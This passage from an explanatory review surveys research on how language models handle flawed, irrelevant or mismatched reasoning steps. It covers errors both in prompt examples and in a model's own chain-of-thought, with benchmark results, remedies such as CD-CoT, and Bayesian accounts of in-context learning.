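The main model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with three examples in the prompt. Each figure below is its accuracy in percent on 300 questions, averaged over five runs. The figures for irrelevant and inaccurate sentences are also averaged over the three noise ratios.

| Task | No examples | Sound | Irrelevant | Inaccurate | Inaccurate, ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
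| Base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Commands, same length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| Commands, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 28.3 |

On base-9 problems, examples with irrelevant sentences produced 64% of the gain that sound examples did, and examples with stray sums produced 15%. These gains are relative to a prompt that has no examples but still asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages measure how much of the benefit of having examples remains and are not directly comparable with Wang's.

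At the highest noise ratio, base-9 accuracy with stray sums in the examples was 6.0%, slightly below the 7.2% without any examples, but that gap is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The drop on family relations was much clearer, from 40.0% without examples to 28.3% at the highest ratio.

Commands behaved differently. Irrelevant and inaccurate sentences did about equal damage, and neither came close to canceling the gain.

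Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of insertions per example. One irrelevant sentence left base-9 accuracy at 46.4%, while six lowered it to 25.3%. One stray sum lowered it to 34.8%, and six to 6.2%. On commands, one insertion of either kind lowered accuracy by five to seven points, and more insertions had little further effect.

More examples helped when the noise was light. With two stray sums in each example, accuracy on base 9 rose from 17.5% with one example to 25.6% with five. With six stray sums in each, it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if one noisy example is better than none, more of them will help. Their own base-9 results contradict this, since one example with six stray sums beat none (11.3% against 7.2%), but accuracy fell when more were added.

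The irrelevant sentences furthest from the topic did the most harm. At the highest ratio, accuracy on base 9 was 26.6% with trivia about physics and chemistry, 30.6% with unhelpful remarks that mentioned base 9, and 33.0% with general remarks about how to carry digits. The remarks about carrying may have helped partly by reminding the model of the method.

### Other models

Zhou and colleagues tested three more models at the middle noise ratio. All date from 2023 or early 2024.

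| Base-9 accuracy (%) | No examples | Sound | Irrelevant | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 12.7 | 88.0 | 72.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.9 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Gemini Pro was by far the best at base 9, but it lost 67 points when the stray sums were added. It kept 79% of its gain with irrelevant sentences but only 11% with inaccurate ones. Llama 2 could barely do the task to begin with, so its small losses aren't evidence that it can ignore the added sentences.

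On family relations, inaccurate examples lowered Gemini Pro's score from 55.6% to 33.5%, well below its 42.9% without examples. Mixtral and Llama 2 stayed above their scores without examples. In Wang's experiments, bad examples had the least effect on models that already had the skill, but on this task they hurt the two stronger models most.

### Sound rationales attached to the wrong examples

In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept every sentence sound but swapped parts between the three examples. Swapping the questions separated each rationale from its own question, swapping the answers separated it from its own answer, and swapping the rationales separated it from both.

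| Exchanged | Base 9 (%) | Family relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Questions | 45.5 | 38.7 |
| Answers | 35.7 | 39.8 |
| Rationales | 34.5 | 39.7 |
| *No examples* | *7.2* | *40.0* |

On the base 9 task, swapping the questions lowered GPT-3.5's score by one point. The other two swaps, which both paired a rationale with an answer it didn't lead to, lowered the score by 11 to 12 points. GPT-3.5's performance therefore depended much more on whether the answer followed from the rationale than on whether the rationale fit the question.

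On base 9, exchanged rationales kept 70% of the gain, compared with 15% for rationales with stray sums. An exchanged rationale shows the whole procedure with numbers from a different base-9 sum, while a stray sum interrupts the procedure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that noise inside a rationale does more harm than a mismatch between the parts of an example. This is right for stray sums, but for irrelevant sentences it depends on the amount. Accuracy was 39.3% at the lowest ratio of irrelevant sentences, better than with exchanged rationales, and 26.6% at the highest.

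They also conclude that mismatched examples are better than none. This does not hold for family relations, where all three exchanges produced slightly lower scores than using no examples.

### Voting and self-correction

The simplest remedy is to sample several answers and take the most common one, though this fails if most samples contain the same kind of mistake. With five samples, GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy rose to 61.5% when the examples were sound, 42.1% when they included irrelevant sentences and 18.5% when they included stray sums. Voting helped in every case but did not close the gap, and accuracy reached only 7.5% at the highest ratio of stray sums.

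Much of this gain may just undo randomness the experiment had added. Zhou and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 1, where it fairly often picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 0, where it picks the most probable token, a single answer was right 61.0% of the time with sound examples, almost the same as with voting.

Self-correction did worse. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to review its answer for problems and improve it. This cut base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3% when the prompt examples were sound, and from 32.1% to 15.0% when they contained irrelevant sentences. When they contained stray sums, it made little difference (13.1% before, 14.8% after). When the researchers stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, accuracy with stray sums reached 24.8%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance.

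Another method masked random parts of the examples and had the model fill the gaps, with a vote over five attempts. On family relations it scored 57.8% with irrelevant sentences and 56.3% with false ones, compared with 52.0% for sound rationales with voting. Judging by the logs, this may be because the model tended to skip repairing a noisy rationale and write only the answer, which left examples without any steps. GPT-3.5 apparently didn't need steps in the family examples, so that task is a poor test of how much flawed steps still help.

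### Rewriting the examples

Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, CD-CoT (contrastive denoising with noisy chain-of-thought), requires one sound example and uses it to repair the others.

1. The model receives the sound example and one noisy example, along with the information that the second explanation is "distracted", and rewrites that explanation. It does this five times for each noisy example.
2. The program discards rewrites that no longer end in the example's known answer. From the rest it picks two at random for each example, which makes two complete prompts.
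3. The program adds the sound example and the test question to each prompt, and the model answers five times in all, twice with one prompt and three times with the other.
4. The most common answer wins.

Step 2 checks only the answer, so a bad rationale can pass. Even so, base-9 accuracy rose to 59.2% with irrelevant sentences and 53.7% with stray sums. The average improvement across all five tasks was 17.8 points, though on base 9 the procedure used about six times as many tokens as a single plain attempt.

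The method also depends on the model's ability to do the rewriting. At the middle noise ratio, it raised Gemini Pro's accuracy from 21.2% to 76.7% when the examples contained stray sums. Llama 2 gained nothing there, and Mixtral's accuracy with irrelevant sentences fell from 16.3% to 8.7%.

A person normally supplies the sound example. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, the model needed 50 attempts at one base-9 question to get two right answers. With one of those answers as the sound example, CD-CoT reached 47.0% at the middle ratio, compared with about 60% with an example written by a person.

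### Marking a wrong rationale as wrong

A bad rationale can also be useful if the prompt labels it as bad. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 four examples, each with a correct explanation followed by a "wrong explanation". A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers, equations and names in the correct ones. In one example, James writes three pages to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 624 pages a year. In the wrong explanation, he writes 624 pages a week and 12 a year.

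Accuracy rose from 69.2% with ordinary examples to 79.0% with the paired ones on GSM8K, and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. With voting, GSM8K accuracy rose from 71.0% to 86.2%. The type of error made little difference in a preliminary test on GSM8K with handmade errors. Accuracy was 76.0% with invalid steps and 79% to 80% with the other four types, including the rationale about Patricia's hair.

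The baseline of ordinary rationales was weak on three of the seven test sets, where it did worse than examples without steps. On SVAMP's word problems, for instance, ordinary rationales scored 67.2%, examples without steps 69.3%, and the paired prompts 81.6%. The paired prompts also contain more text, so their gain may not come from the contrast between right and wrong rationales.

NoRa is a better control because Zhou and colleagues tried the same idea on their noisy examples. The figures below are for GPT-3.5 on base 9, with six stray sums in each noisy example.

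| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Three noisy | 6.0 |
| One sound | 24.8 |
| One sound, three noisy | 16.1 |
| The same, with voting | 24.3 |
| One sound, three noisy marked as wrong | 30.7 |
| One sound, three noisy rewritten | 37.0 |
| The same, with voting (CD-CoT) | 47.0 |
| Four sound | 50.8 |
| Four sound, with voting | 67.3 |

Adding three noisy examples to a sound one lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 16.1%. Marking the noisy examples as wrong raised accuracy to 30.7%, higher than with the sound example alone, so much of the harm came from presenting the stray sums as something to imitate. At the lowest noise ratio, marking them made almost no difference (37.2% against 36.5%). Rewriting the noisy examples worked better than marking them, and using four sound examples worked better still.

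### Irrelevant text in the question

Researchers studied distracting sentences in questions before they studied them in rationales. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), accuracy fell substantially, even on problems the models had solved without the added sentence. Voting helped, and so did prompt examples that contained irrelevant text. Those examples presumably show a solution that leaves out the irrelevant sentence, whereas NoRa's examples include one in the solution itself.

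In GSM-NoOp, part of their GSM-Symbolic test, Mirzadeh and colleagues made the irrelevant text more misleading by adding a clause to each problem that seems to matter, such as a remark that five of Leah's chocolates were smaller than the rest. They reported drops of up to 65% but did not release the problems. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test and added two controls. Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 78.0% of those with a misleading clause. It solved 89.8% with a neutral clause containing the same numbers and 94.1% with a neutral clause containing no numbers. Extra length therefore had little effect, an irrelevant number lowered accuracy by about five points, and suggesting that the number mattered lowered it by about twelve more.

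When the model answered without steps, the tempting clause cut its accuracy from 24.1% to 14.0%, a relative loss of about two fifths, compared with less than a fifth when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing out steps made the model harder to distract, but it still used the tempting number in its calculations.

Qu and Gomes traced the failure to the layers where the model selects which operations to perform. They doubled the output of 134 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads were already counteracting the distracting clause, but too weakly. The model then solved 51% of the problems it had gotten wrong because of the clause. Doubling the output of a similar number of heads elsewhere let it solve 19%.

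The amount of irrelevant text matters too. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with 1 to 15 irrelevant facts and counted a solution as right only if every step was right. With more irrelevant facts, Grok 3 Beta's score on five-step problems fell from 43% to 19%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less.

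### Are reasoning models still distracted?

Irrelevant sentences distract reasoning models, though usually less than older models. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used math problems in Bangla, distracting sentences lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Ordinary models given five worked examples lost up to 41 points, with Qwen 2.5 3B falling from 53.7% to 13.0%. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Sentences about people or things related to those in the problem lowered accuracy most, whereas in NoRa's rationales the most remote trivia did. A related quantity in a question is easy to mistake for part of the problem, but a rationale already shows which quantities to use.

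*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on harder questions, with a random document, an unrelated conversation or a misleading text placed beside each question. The misleading texts resembled the question but did not help answer it.

| Score (%) | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated conversation | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
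| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |

Every score fell. AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point drop is about two problems, but Gemini's losses on GPQA and DeepSeek-R1's 35-point loss on AIME are too large to dismiss. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model. It is the relative drop in a harmonic mean of eleven scores, which one very low score can pull down sharply.

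Lee and colleagues also report that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. Question difficulty may partly explain this, since harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

The effect of training on distracting material depended on the method. Qwen3 4B scored 18.7% on AIME 2025 when random documents were placed beside the questions. Fine-tuning it on problems with distractors lowered the score to 11.3%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 27.7%. Adding a reward for picking out the helpful information in the rationale brought the score to 28.8%, a negligible gain on a test of 30 problems.

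## Why a wrong example can still help

On school arithmetic, text-davinci-002 lost only about a quarter of the benefit of sound examples when the eight solutions in its prompt were illogical. In base 9, GPT-3.5 lost nearly all of the benefit when its prompt included a few stray sums. The usual explanation for the small loss on school arithmetic is that the model had already learned arithmetic from its training text, so the examples only show it which task to do and how to set out the answer, which illogical examples can also do.

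### Examples with random answers

The best-known evidence comes from examples that don't include reasoning steps. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples with randomly chosen answers. All 26 test sets had a limited choice of answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The six models ranged in size from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3).

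Examples with random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Some random answers are right by luck, so Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong answers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the gain from examples on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

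Other changes often hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the answer from the text. Examples that contained only texts or only answers worked about as well as no examples, or worse.

Min and colleagues connect this with Reynolds and McDonell's earlier idea that examples serve for "task location". A model already associates a glowing review with the word "positive", and the examples show that this is the association the user wants. The evidence is limited because none of the tasks required the model to write out steps, and one model lost nearly 14 points on one test set. Kim and colleagues later found that reversed labels, with every "positive" turned into "negative", lower accuracy substantially.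 Unlike random labels, reversed labels consistently follow a wrong rule.

### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. They assume that each training document follows a hidden "concept". A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is reading. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the same skill leads the model to "Polish". In symbols,

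$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \, d(\text{concept}).$$

The prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to how common the concept was in training (its prior) times how well it fits the examples. Compared with the true concept, the fit of a rival concept θ changes with the number of examples *n* as

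$$\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta)),$$

where *r_n* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r_n* settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially.

Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the concepts are "distinguishable", meaning that the difference between the concepts' predictions, added up over an example's tokens, exceeds the error from the unnatural joins between examples. Biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for instance. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process, a hidden Markov model, generates the text, that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt appeared in training. It also assumes that the examples are sound, but Zhou and colleagues, who built the NoRa test, extended the condition to noisy rationales and showed that noise can raise the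 error by making the prompt less like the training text.

### A worked calculation

Suppose there are only two concepts, "solve this as usual" and "follow the faulty rule in the examples", and each bad example is three times as likely under the faulty rule as under the usual method. Three examples multiply the odds of the faulty rule by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the prior odds were 99 to 1 for the usual method, they become 99 to 27, and the usual method has a probability of 99/126, or 79%. If the prior odds were even, they become 1 to 27, and the usual method has a probability of 1/28, or 4%.

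| Probability of the usual method | No examples | 3 bad examples | 5 bad examples | 8 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds 99 to 1 | 99% | 79% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Prior odds even | 50% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

School arithmetic resembles the upper row, because the training text contains many ordinary word problems and few bad arguments that happen to end in the right answer. Eight examples would still overturn odds of 99 to 1, but in practice eight invalid examples did little harm, probably because each was wrong in its own way and so they didn't add up to evidence for any one faulty rule.

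The base 9 task is closer to the lower row, or worse. GPT-3.5 solved few of these problems without examples, so it had no reliable method to fall back on. The irrelevant sums were correct in base 10, and they pushed the model toward adding in base 10, which is its strongest tendency but the wrong method for this task.

The calculation also suggests why more bad examples can suddenly matter. Yang and colleagues found that false rationales were nearly harmless with four or five examples but halved accuracy with 40. In the table, the switch comes sooner, after the fourth example. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a Bayesian model to the accuracy of language models on a graph task, has evidence build up more slowly than the context grows. Its tipping point is

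$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where *b* is the prior log-odds of the new rule, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly further evidence loses force. If *N* counts examples, *b* = −ln 99 and γ = ln 3, the tipping point is 4.2 examples when α is 0 and about 17 when α is 0.5. A moderate discount for repetition is therefore enough to put the switch between five and 40 examples.

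### What the account leaves unexplained

Nobody has measured the prior odds or the strength of each example separately from the accuracies they are supposed to explain. Because both values can be chosen freely, the account can fit almost any result after the fact. It becomes testable only with a further assumption, such as that more skilled models have stronger priors. Flan-PaLM fits that assumption, since bad examples did not lower its accuracy on GSM8K, but the results on NoRa's questions about family relations contradict it, since false sentences hurt the stronger models most.

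Harm from good examples is even harder to explain. Under the theorem, adding sound examples should bring the model closer to the best possible prediction. However, *From Harm to Help* found that three excellent solutions to related problems hurt reasoning models more than one did. Xie and colleagues saw cases in their small artificial data set where the model did better with no examples than with a few, but their proof concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit.

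Language models also may not be Bayesian at all. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this condition, known as the martingale property, but also cites work that finds their behavior consistent with Bayesian learning. The calculation above is best read as a rough picture of how habit and evidence compete, not as a description of what happens inside the model.

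### Do recent models need examples at all?

If examples mainly identify the task, they should add little for a model that recognizes the task from the question and already writes steps. Cheng and colleagues found this for Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, even when they selected examples by several established methods. The few gains over using no examples were tiny. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the traditional examples from 2022, but only occasionally beat no examples.

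Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they no longer need examples in the prompt. They also show that Qwen2.5 7B gave the examples little attention, which is the weight a model puts on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Low attention is weak evidence for their explanation, because a small weight on the right tokens can still change an answer.

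Developers have largely stopped using examples with reasoning models. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek tests its models without examples because they may lower scores, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series models. *Absurd World* (2026), which makes real-world problems absurd in various ways, reports lower accuracy with examples for nearly all the models it covers. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% without examples to between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the version of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 89% to 67% on one version. So an unfamiliar setting is not enough to make examples useful, at least when a model can already solve the problem without them.

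Other results suggest that examples can still change how a model reasons. Yang and colleagues replaced short handwritten solutions with long ones from reasoning models, which included reflection and backtracking. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K rose from 26.8% to 45.7%. The instruction-tuned version improved less, from 77.0% to 82.5%, but its accuracy on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words rose from 41.7% to as high as 88.3%. The models copied the longer style, and their output was several times as long, which may account for part of the gain.

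Wang and colleagues made examples useful for strong models too. The model first compares the example with the new question and writes down which techniques carry over. It then solves the question from those notes, without seeing the example's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The examples evidently contained something useful, although the extra steps may also have helped.

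### When the task is new

Min and colleagues warned that examples might not work for a task the model had not already learned in training. Several later experiments suggest that models can follow a procedure that appears only in the prompt.

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) gave Codex three additions worked out digit by digit, with every carry explained. The answers in these examples had at most five digits, but Codex then did additions with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly. Whenever its final answer was right, all its steps were right too.

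The team then put wrong digits into the worked steps. Errors in a minority of the steps did little harm, but errors in every step reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Addition is a very familiar task, so familiarity alone doesn't protect a model from bad examples. A Bayesian can reply that these examples were unusually detailed, enough to outweigh that familiarity. Three examples of five digits each contain 15 steps, and if each step favored the faulty rule 3 to 1, the combined odds would be about 14 million to 1. On either account, the model was following the steps it had been shown. The invalid word problems may have been harmless partly because they contained no consistent procedure to follow.

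Newer evidence comes from clock and calendar arithmetic, where a minute after 1:59 AM can be 3:00 AM because the clocks have gone forward. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B answered 10.2% of realistic questions correctly without examples and 51.8% with eight examples that showed only questions and answers. A written statement of the rules and the answer format raised the share of well-formed answers from 29.4% to 64.2%, but raised accuracy only to 13.2%. The examples must therefore have conveyed more than the format. Phi-4, a larger model, gained 17 points from the written statement alone, so models differ considerably in how much they need examples.

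In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) looked inside models working on a task that is certainly new. The model reads a random walk through a grid whose squares are named after fruits, sees a few pairs that illustrate "two steps to the right", and must make the same move from another fruit. Models had failed at this in earlier work. Accuracy improved for all nine models when the prompt also contained complete solved examples, each with the fruits in different places. The examples helped even when they came from a grid of a different shape.

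The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity. It worked equally well with no examples and with 32, so the examples had not helped the model build its map. But erasing the map damaged predictions more when there were examples, which means the model was relying on it more. This falls between the two views, because the examples were necessary for a new task but worked by getting the model to use information it already had.

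The two processes can also coexist. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads. Recognition heads identify the kind of task, while learning heads use the answers in the examples to favor the right answer. On prompts that combine two tasks, such as naming a capital and transforming a word, each task has its own set of learning heads.

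### A theory of errors in examples

Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, analyzed a case where everything has to come from the examples. Each example has a question *x*, a list of *d* random numbers; a step *z* = β·*x*, a weighted sum of them; and an answer *y* = *z* + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The weights β are new in every prompt, so no earlier habit can help. The model is a single simplified attention layer, far smaller than any real language model. After *D* examples, it predicts the answer to a new question *x_q* as

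$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left[ w_x \, (x_i \cdot x_q) + w_z \, (z_i \cdot \hat{z}_q) \right] y_i.$$

Each example's answer counts in proportion to how closely its question and step match the new question and ẑ_q, the model's own estimate of the new question's step. The *w*'s are learned weights. An error in an example's step distorts both ẑ_q and the comparison with it.

Cui and colleagues conclude that random errors in the steps always hurt more than errors in the answers, whose effect they call negligible. Their simulation agrees, but "always" is too strong. By their own formula, the best model gives steps the relative weight

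$$w_z = \frac{(d-1)\sigma^2 - 2}{(d-1)\sigma^2 + 2},$$

which is zero when, for example, *d* = 3 and σ² = 1. Errors in the steps then can't matter, while errors in the answers still can. Experiments with real models are split as well. In NoRa's base-9 test, stray sums did far more harm than exchanged answers, whereas Yang and colleagues found comparable damage from false rationales and false answers with 40 examples.

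Cui and colleagues also tried examples that show a wrong solution labeled as wrong, explain the mistake, and then give the correct solution. This helped in most cases, though it doesn't follow from their theory, which has no labels or explanations. Across five tasks, GPT-3.5 gained an average of 2.9 points with the explanations and 1.0 without them. On a set of questions about a table of penguins, wrong solutions that models had produced themselves worked better than handmade ones for three of the four models. DeepSeek 67B scored 88.4% with the model-produced errors and 82.9% with the handmade ones.

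## Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning as it answers

Flawed steps can also appear in the rationale that a model writes as it answers. To find out how much one bad step matters there, researchers insert it themselves:

1. The model solves a problem step by step, and the researchers keep the rationale if the answer is right.
2. They alter one step. In Leah's problem, 32 + 42 = 74 might become 32 + 42 = 84.
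3. They delete everything after the altered step. If "74 − 35 = 39" stayed in the text, the model could simply copy the 39.
4. The model continues from the altered step as if it had written that step itself.
5. The researchers compare the new answer with the old one.

If the inserted error changes 74 to 84 and the model continues with 84 − 35 = 49, the error has propagated. If the model still answers 39, it has recovered, whether or not it adds a remark such as "wait, that should be 74". The test measures how often one bad step changes the answer. Because it starts from right answers and has no answer-only baseline, it can't measure how much of the gain from chain-of-thought is retained.

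### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test along with three others. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant made by Anthropic. It wrote 100 rationales, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice test sets.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each rationale short and asked for the answer immediately. In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. For each test, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original rationale remained, and used the area above the curve as a score. The score ranges from 0, if the answer never changed, to 1, if it always did.

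| Test set | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
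| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reliance on the rationale varied widely across datasets. Removing it entirely changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. LogiQA was unusual because its answers depended heavily on the rationale, even though the rationale raised accuracy by only one point.

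In one AQuA question, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. An inserted error changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then worked out 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, even though the right answer was slightly closer to 6%. The mistake scores may be a little too high because the model wrote a new ending each time, which can change an answer even without an inserted error.

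In one of the other two tests, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of each rationale. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording did not seem to matter. The other test replaced the rationale with filler tokens, which did not raise accuracy on any set.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often writing steps changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers depended more on the steps when the sums were harder or the model was smaller. This suggests models rely on written steps mainly for problems they can't solve without them.

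### Thirteen models finish a faulty solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 newer models, from one with 3 billion parameters to large commercial models of late 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a GSM8K reference solution, either intact or altered, and asked it to finish, so the models were continuing reasoning they had not written. They tested each of five types of alteration on 100 problems.

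| Accuracy, intact → altered | False sum | Changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% |
| Mistral Large | 97% → 89% | 97% → 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 90% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% → 96% | 100% → 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% → 98% | 99% → 96% |
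| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% |

Inserting a false sum lowered the scores of the two smallest models by 56 and 58 points, and those of models with around 8 billion parameters by 25 to 35 points. The large models' scores dropped by at most 8 points, and those of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not drop at all. With 100 problems, a difference of two or three points can easily be due to chance.

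Most of the steps with changed units were still true. In one problem, a window cleaner needs 10 minutes for each of 16 groups of windows, and the altered step gives the total as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. GPT-4o mini answered 9,600, although the question asked for minutes. Some other questions did not specify a unit, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from answers that were right in a different unit.

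The remaining alterations did less harm. Removing steps lowered scores by 2 points on average, though Ministral 3B's score fell by 15. Adding a false equation and attributing it to the problem's author lowered scores by 3 points on average, with the largest drop, 17 points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered scores by 0 to 6 points. The researchers kept the original solution and put the extra sentences between its steps. In their example, about the age of someone called Rachel, the text still states the answer, that she is 19, and adds that 19 is her favorite number. A model only had to copy the answer, so the result is weak evidence about how irrelevant sentences affect unfinished reasoning.

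### Harder tasks, more propagation

GSM8K is easy for most of these models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether bad steps do more harm on harder tasks. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They kept 7,691 rationales that had at least three steps and a correct answer, and altered a step one quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. This produced 21,238 continuations.

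On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or swapped an operation, such as plus for minus. On the other two datasets, they altered the text in one of five ways: confidently stating a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a false analogy, or contradicting a premise. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

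| Error propagation (normal accuracy) | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on the sets where the model was less accurate. But GSM8K was also the only set with numerical errors, so the difference could come from the type of error. To separate the effects of accuracy and error type, Jia and Mu put text errors into GSM8K rationales and numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

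| Error propagation, Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text errors | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu stress the contrast between 6.5% and 64.5%, but those two figures differ in both task and type of error. Moving from GSM8K to the harder task, multistep arithmetic, adds 61 points with numerical errors and 12 with text errors. The two types of error differ by only 3 points on GSM8K but by 46 on multistep arithmetic. So difficulty matters for both types of error, and the type matters a great deal on hard arithmetic, where the next calculation uses the wrong number directly. On two tasks about logic and counting, numerical errors did slightly less harm than text errors.

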